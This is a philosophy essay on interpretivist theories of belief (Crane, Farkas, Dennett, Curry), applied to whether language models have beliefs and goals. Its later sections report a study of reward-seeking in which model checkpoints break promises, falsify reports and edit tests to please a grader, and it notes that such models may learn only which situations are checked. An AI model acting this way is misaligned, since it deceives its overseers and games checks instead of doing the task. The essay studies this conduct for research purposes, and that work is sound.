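1. Suppose that people have an attitude only if someone interprets them as having it.
2. To interpret Maja as wanting to leave, Sofia has to judge that she does, and this judgement is itself an attitude.
3. So Sofia makes the judgement only if someone interprets her as making it.
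4. That interpreter also has to make a judgement, which needs another interpreter, and so on without end.

On this supposition, nobody's attitude could get its content, because each would depend on another for it. Crane and Farkas stop the regress at Sofia's judgement, which is conscious and which they hold has its content without anyone interpreting it. Toon defends a more sweeping fictionalism in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, where he argues that the idea of the mind as an inner world of representations is a useful fiction. Critics of such views object that make-believe is itself a state of mind, though Toon thinks he can meet the objection. Crane and Farkas avoid it because they don't treat conscious thought as fiction.

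Dennett's best reply is to reject the first step. In *True Believers* he makes belief depend on whether the intentional strategy would succeed if someone used it, and he says the patterns are there "whether or not we care to see them". Sofia's judgement then only has to be part of such a pattern. Nobody has to interpret her, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water. This seems to defeat the regress. The regress argument works against the view that interpreters create beliefs by ascribing them, but Dennett doesn't hold that view.

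The American philosopher Devin Curry defends a position between these two in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence* (2021). He describes George, who pretends to be a principled vegetarian to impress his boss, Nadia. She wrongly concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. George lacks the belief because he doesn't fit her model of someone who has it, which includes refusing burgers when alone. On this account, beliefs depend on interpreters' models but not on their verdicts, so someone can have a belief without anyone interpreting them.

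The drawback is that there could be no beliefs in a world without interpreters. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, accepts this and compares belief to the nutritiousness of a peach, which depends on there being animals that can digest it. He also quotes Dennett's 1987 remark that the patterns are objective but "not out there entirely independent of us". If having a model requires having beliefs, a regress threatens again. Dennett does better to say that a pattern can exist before anyone can notice it.

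Even then, Dennett faces a charge of circularity. He explains belief by the success of a strategy that consists in attributing beliefs, whereas we can explain solubility without using the idea of solubility. *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad* (2016) finds a similar circle in his treatment of rationality and argues that his appeal to evolution doesn't remove it. Dennett might describe the strategy as a calculation that predicts a creature's movements from facts about its history and needs. But his rules require the predictor to select the relevant truths and the rational action, and nobody has shown how to state these rules without mental terms. This matters more for Dennett than for Crane, who is willing to take representation as basic.

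Crane and Farkas's way of stopping the regress is also questionable. Sofia may know by direct awareness that a thought is occurring, but the regress concerns what gives the thought its content. Carol on Westminster Bridge can consciously think "that is Parliament" while still confusing parliament with government, so her conscious thought seems no more definite than her belief. Majeed argues in *The Indeterminacy of Unconscious Belief* that Crane's reasons for thinking unconscious beliefs are indeterminate support the view Crane opposes, that conscious and unconscious attitudes represent the world in the same way. If that is right, Crane needs another reason to exempt conscious thoughts from interpretation.

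### What is left of the realism

Crane's view changed more between 2015 and 2022 than the shared talk of models suggests. In 2015, he said that there is a fact about what someone believes, however hard it is to express. In 2022, he and Farkas said that before Maja reflected, there was "no hard fact" that made it true or false that she wanted to move. There were facts about her dispositions, but however complex these were, they didn't amount to a fact about whether she had the desire. The 2017 paper takes an intermediate position. In it, Crane called it indeterminate whether Sam believed in his son's talent, but he didn't yet conclude that many ordinary belief ascriptions are literally false.

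The two papers with Farkas don't entirely agree with each other either. In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas say simply that there are beliefs, and add that if their view counts as instrumentalism, "then so be it". The difference depends on how strictly an ascription is read. "She wants to leave" is false of Maja if it means that she has all the dispositions of someone who wants to leave, but it may be true if it means only that there is a pattern of that kind in her dispositions. The looser reading seems closer to ordinary speech, since people who say that a friend wants to emigrate accept that she may sometimes hesitate.

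Either reading weakens the argument from *The Mechanical Mind* about the man with the umbrella, which assumed a fact about which of his two reasons moved him. In *Mental fact and mental fiction*, reasons are standing states that people pick out by modelling. Maja may say that she wants to move for her children's sake, while a model that gives more weight to her frustration at work explains her behaviour better. One explanation can still be better than another, but there may not be a separate state for each reason, one of which caused her behaviour. The Worldview as a whole still accounts for what she does, so Crane can remain a realist about the mind's causal role, but he has given up the idea that each belief we correctly ascribe must be a separate cause.

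On individual beliefs, Dennett now looks like a stronger realist than Crane. In *Real Patterns*, he compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which he regards as real because they are good abstract objects for describing real forces. An exact and true description of a lopsided planet can include its centre of gravity, but it cannot say that the planet's mass is evenly spread. Dennett can treat the hotel guest's mistake as an exception to a real pattern, so the guest's belief about his room remains real. He too allowed for ties between rival interpretations like Ali's and Sofia's, but he expected them to be rare in practice, while Crane and his co-author think that mixed dispositions are common on complicated questions. The volume containing Maja's story, *Mental Fictionalism*, edited by Demeter, Parent and Toon (2022), ends with a chapter by Dennett called "Am I a Fictionalist?"

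Crane and Dennett still disagree about consciousness and about what must underlie the pattern in a believer's behavior. In 2017, Crane said that a creature with a worldview has a capacity whose purpose is to represent the world as it is. Block's look-up machine has no such capacity, however predictable its conversation is. Crane can therefore deny that the machine believes anything, even though he no longer expects to find a separate state for each belief in creatures that do have beliefs.

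## What follows for the beliefs and goals of AI systems

Language models now hold the kind of conversation that Block imagined, without a table of stored answers. Crane's main published statements on AI predate today's chatbots and mostly concern the more general question of whether running a program could be enough for thinking.

### What Crane has said about thinking machines

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", meaning a kind of adding and subtracting. Crane replies in the 2003 edition of *The Mechanical Mind* that "reasoning is not just reckoning". He sums up the argument in *Consciousness and the mechanical mind* by saying that we have no good reason to believe that being a computer is enough to make something think. A machine that runs a program might still think because of something else about it, such as what its inner states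 represent.

John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument for a conclusion of this kind. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for answering Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands nothing he writes, so following a program can't be enough for understanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle also relies on the claim that brains cause minds, which Crane's conclusion doesn't require. The argument is less decisive about belief than about language because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, a robot might have the beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding any language.

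Crane returned to the subject in the *Times Literary Supplement* with *Computers don't give a damn* (2020), a review of Brian Cantwell Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the University of Toronto's summary, Smith argues that AI systems are good at "reckoning" but nowhere near "judgment", which is deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Crane's 2003 remark about reckoning doesn't depend on that standard, since he thinks a dog has beliefs even though it has no ethical commitments. According to the review's subtitle, genuine thinking machines are improbable, though newspaper editors often write subtitles.

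In the opening, which RealClearBooks (2020) reprinted, Crane concedes a good deal to AI. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and Crane suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about the timing. Also in 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said that no chess program could play even amateur chess. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and its Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Better performance refuted Dreyfus's claim about what computers could do, but it doesn't refute Crane's argument in *The Mechanical Mind*, which is about what makes something a thinker.

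The examples in the review are dated, though. The models in the experiment described below write working software and produce pages of reasoning about who will score it. People also now make claims about existing systems that were once predictions about future ones. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called one system "increasingly self-aware" (Daily Nous, *AI Development and Consciousness*, 2025). By February 2026 the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) was arguing against authors who credit AI with human-level intelligence. They define general intelligence by success at "cognitive" tasks, which Feser says is circular if a cognitive task is just one that requires intelligence.

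Crane's attitude to conscious machines is clearer in his recent TLS review of Michael Pollan's book on consciousness, *A World Appears*. Grunberg's *Fact* quotes a passage in which Crane calls Pollan "refreshingly assertive and sceptical" about them. Pollan sides with Block and others who hold that consciousness is biological rather than computational. Crane evidently approves of the scepticism, but in this passage he reports Pollan's view without arguing for it himself. The passage is also about consciousness, and leaves open whether a machine without consciousness could have beliefs.

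### "Sort of" believing, and flying to Turin

Dennett thought a machine could have something short of full belief. In a 2007 reply to critics who held that only whole animals can think, he said that a young child can "sort of believe" that her daddy is a doctor without fully understanding what a doctor is. In the same way, a robot can sort of believe there is an open door a few feet ahead. Dennett needed these weaker beliefs to explain how a person with full beliefs could be built from parts that have only a little of what belief involves.

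Dennett was much less relaxed about machines that pass for people. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay in *The Atlantic*, he warned that AI lets anyone produce fake people who can deceive others online. He argued that we find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards something that talks sensibly, and that this makes us easy to exploit. He wanted governments to punish those who make or pass on counterfeit people, as they do with counterfeit money.

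On Dennett's theory, a chatbot whose behaviour we can predict by treating it as a believer is a real believer. It can still be a fake person, because Dennett never thought that every intentional system was a person. The chess computer was an intentional system, and nobody owed it any trust. People may also be more inclined to take the intentional stance towards a chatbot than its behaviour justifies. Someone who takes a chatbot for a loyal friend will correctly predict its next kind remark but be wrong about what it does when a scammer changes its instructions.

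In his 2015 paper on models, Crane quotes Dennett's remark about the robot and agrees that we can stretch mental words beyond their usual cases. He compares this to how we use the word "fly". If a child asks whether people can fly, the natural answer is no, because people don't have wings. But someone who says she is flying to Turin is telling the truth, and correcting her would be a bad joke. People extended the word's use when aeroplanes arrived, without giving it a second meaning, and Crane thinks neuroscientists have extended "represents" and "thinks" to brains in much the same way.

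Crane doesn't apply the comparison to AI in that paper, but nothing in it seems to rule this out. He considers Wittgenstein's remark that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see or to be conscious. A chatbot behaves like a human being for as long as the conversation lasts, which a brain never does. So if it is acceptable to say that the brain thinks, it should also be acceptable to say that the model believes.

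The comparison doesn't settle which conclusions still hold when a word is extended to new cases. A passenger who flies to Turin really does travel through the air, but she can't fly without an aircraft. Likewise, "the model believes that the file is missing" may correctly predict what the model will do next without implying that it has a point of view. The dog and the child in Crane's paper, by contrast, each have "a conscious perspective on the world" for a belief ascription to describe. Crane adds that the important distinction is between conscious states, which have their content intrinsically, and all other mental states, although he doesn't defend this claim there.

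On Crane's account, a machine without consciousness would lack what ascriptions of mental states describe in the central cases. It is harder to say whether it would lack beliefs, because Crane also holds that beliefs are never conscious and that a zombie might have unconscious mental states. The regress argument from his work with Farkas does not settle the question, because it requires only a conscious interpreter, and an engineer interpreting a machine is one. Crane needs a further argument to show that the thing interpreted must also be conscious.

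### An experiment on what a model believes about its grader

A recent experiment illustrates these differences. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell which the model has learned by watching what it does.

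*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as a model representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers measure it by changing those beliefs and seeing how much the model's behaviour changes.

Telling a model what the grader wants doesn't work well, since the model may treat the statement as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes one case in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model by generating thousands of false documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and continuing its training on them. The documents described what various parties prefer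 but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't just copy the behaviour.

The procedure runs as follows for one harmless choice of programming style, between two ways of building a list in the language Python.

1. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers the compact style, called a comprehension, and users prefer an explicit loop.
2. Another copy trains on documents with these preferences reversed.
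3. Both copies solve the same programming problems.
4. The researchers subtract the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first copy's. A large positive difference means that the model follows the grader.

The documents must set the grader against another party. If they mentioned only the grader, a model that wanted to help users might infer that users like comprehensions too. In early trials, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It read that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and began writing them.

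They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the tendency to follow the grader rose during the run, though the rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the conflict in the documents was between users and the leadership, or between either of them and European law, the difference changed comparatively little.

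The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then can't finish the task without it. One set of documents said the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
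|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained separately, which had learned to cheat on programming tests by editing them. This model's average difference in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Because the documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, the result is good evidence that the method measures something general. But the rise during training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended belief.

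### What "believes" and "seeks" mean here

For Dennett, the late checkpoint believes that the grader rewards finishing if attributing that belief is part of the best way to predict the checkpoint's behaviour. The experiment supports this attribution fairly directly. The researchers gave separate copies of the model different beliefs about the grader, some about programming style and others about honesty. A single desire, to do what the grader rewards, helps predict how both kinds of copy behave. It groups choices about loops, promises and reports that have little else in common, which partly meets Bennett's unity condition. We would not need beliefs to explain the behaviour of a model that had only learned to skip difficult tests, since that simple rule would cover every case.

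Dennett would want to know how far the pattern extends. The researchers found that a model could accurately repeat the false information when asked but still fail to use it in a more complex task. He might say that such a model only sort of believes it. He would also want tests that distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. The researchers' definition deliberately combines the two. Their predicted behavior differs only when the grader has no power over the model.

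On the view in Crane's two books, this experiment would provide evidence that ordinary prediction doesn't. Watching the man with the umbrella leave the house couldn't show which of his two reasons he acted on. Højmark and colleagues face the same problem with a model that might be serving either the grader or the user, and they solve it by intervening. If changing only the content of the documents changes the model's behaviour, something in the model that depends on that content is affecting what it does.

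But that doesn't show what that something is. On the causal view, "it believes that the grader rewards finishing" is true only if the system has a state that represents the grader, correctly or incorrectly, and affects behaviour because of what it represents. Crane would therefore want evidence from inside the model. The paper cites some from Anthropic's work on its Claude Fable 5 model. Researchers found internal patterns that distinguish environments that are easier to exploit from harder ones, and when they suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is much closer to evidence of a belief that causes behaviour, although it concerns another model. Crane would still ask whether the system has a perspective, which *Elements of Mind* requires of anything with a mind.

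On his later view, Crane could accept the researchers' language more readily. Saying that the checkpoint believes something would mean modelling it with a proposition, which is useful if its states change roughly as a reasoner's would. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls the leadership's demand for honesty, notes that the grader runs tests that will fail, and decides to make the promise and break it, which looks like an inference. The triangle illusion suggests a further check, because an inference should respond to new information. If the model learned halfway through a task that the grader had changed its policy, its behaviour should change too.

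The later Crane would be more hesitant to say that the model really seeks reward. Maja's friends were modelling her Worldview, which Crane and Farkas take to be real even if her desire to emigrate isn't. It isn't obvious that a language model has anything comparable. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a feature of a model's behaviour on a certain range of tasks, and they expect that the same model may care about users in a chat and about graders when it programs. Such inconsistency alone can't rule out a Worldview, since Juliet and Sam are inconsistent too. Crane would want to see whether the model's dispositions influence one another, as they do in people.

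Maja also worked out what she wanted by consciously thinking about it. The checkpoint's written reasoning resembles this, but the researchers warn that such reasoning often doesn't match what a model then does, and that a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. A transcript is therefore uncertain evidence even of what causes the behaviour, and the experiment gives no evidence about whether any of it is conscious.

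### The case for real beliefs

Some philosophers think that language models already qualify as believers, or nearly do. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) ask whether a model has internal representations of the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them. They argue that models do have such representations, because they meet the main conditions set by several rival theories of representation. They regard the question about dispositions as unsettled.

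The internal representations would satisfy much of what Crane demanded in *The Mechanical Mind*, particularly where researchers can alter one and see the behaviour change. He wouldn't accept the theories as definitions of representation, because he thinks attempts to define it in non-mental terms have failed. He could still accept the findings as evidence, as he does with findings about brains. The reward-seeking experiment adds evidence about dispositions, a question Goldstein and Levinstein had left open. The model acted in line with a trained-in belief on quite different tasks, but less reliably on some than on others.

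Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), a book-length defence of AI cognition. They start from what people can plainly observe, such as ChatGPT answering questions. They argue that something that answers a question knows the answer, and therefore believes it. Similar steps take them from action to intention and desire. They reject the reply that a model is "just" predicting the next word, since one could describe a brain as just firing neurons. In their view, mistakes don't count against belief either, because people make them too.

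Crane's remarks on flying support the first step of this argument but raise a problem for later ones. They suggest that "ChatGPT answers questions" can be literally true, just as it is literally true that passengers fly. But a word's extended use may not keep all the implications of its original use. Passengers, for example, fly without having wings. Someone could therefore agree that ChatGPT answers questions but deny that answering, in this extended sense, requires knowing. Cappelen and Dever would have to defend each step for machines in particular, since showing that it holds for people isn't enough.

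They deliberately leave consciousness out of their case, as do most defenders of this position, some of whom regard machine consciousness as unlikely. In the podcast *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, Shevlin and Grzankowski discuss why models may have other mental states without it. Evidence of this kind can meet Crane's demand for inner causes and his later demand for a system that is useful to model. It doesn't address his claim that believers such as the dog have a conscious point of view. The dispute therefore depends on whether belief requires such a point of view, which is the claim Crane has argued for least.

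### Predicting goals without settling the question

Engineers can use the intentional stance without first settling whether a system really has goals. A chess player who treats the computer as wanting to win gets good forecasts whether or not it wants anything. Similarly, describing the late checkpoint as seeking reward leads to the prediction that it will keep its promises where it expects the grader to reward honesty, but may break them where the grader is absent, mistaken or rewards only results. Its ordinary test scores would not reveal this, and someone who had seen only the 9 per cent figure might have called the model honest.

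The description also suggests that punishing a reward-seeking model for each broken promise developers catch could fail, because the model may learn only which situations they check. Højmark and colleagues recommend that companies test for reward-seeking throughout training, since good behaviour at the end may have the wrong cause. That advice is sound on Dennett's view and on both of Crane's, because on all three a useful model of a system can guide what people do about it.

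This usefulness has limits that don't depend on philosophy. Talk of goals encourages people to expect more unity than a system may have, and to assume that a model that seeks reward when programming will seek it everywhere. Negative results are also hard to interpret. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small difference on an unfamiliar model might mean only that training on the false documents had failed.
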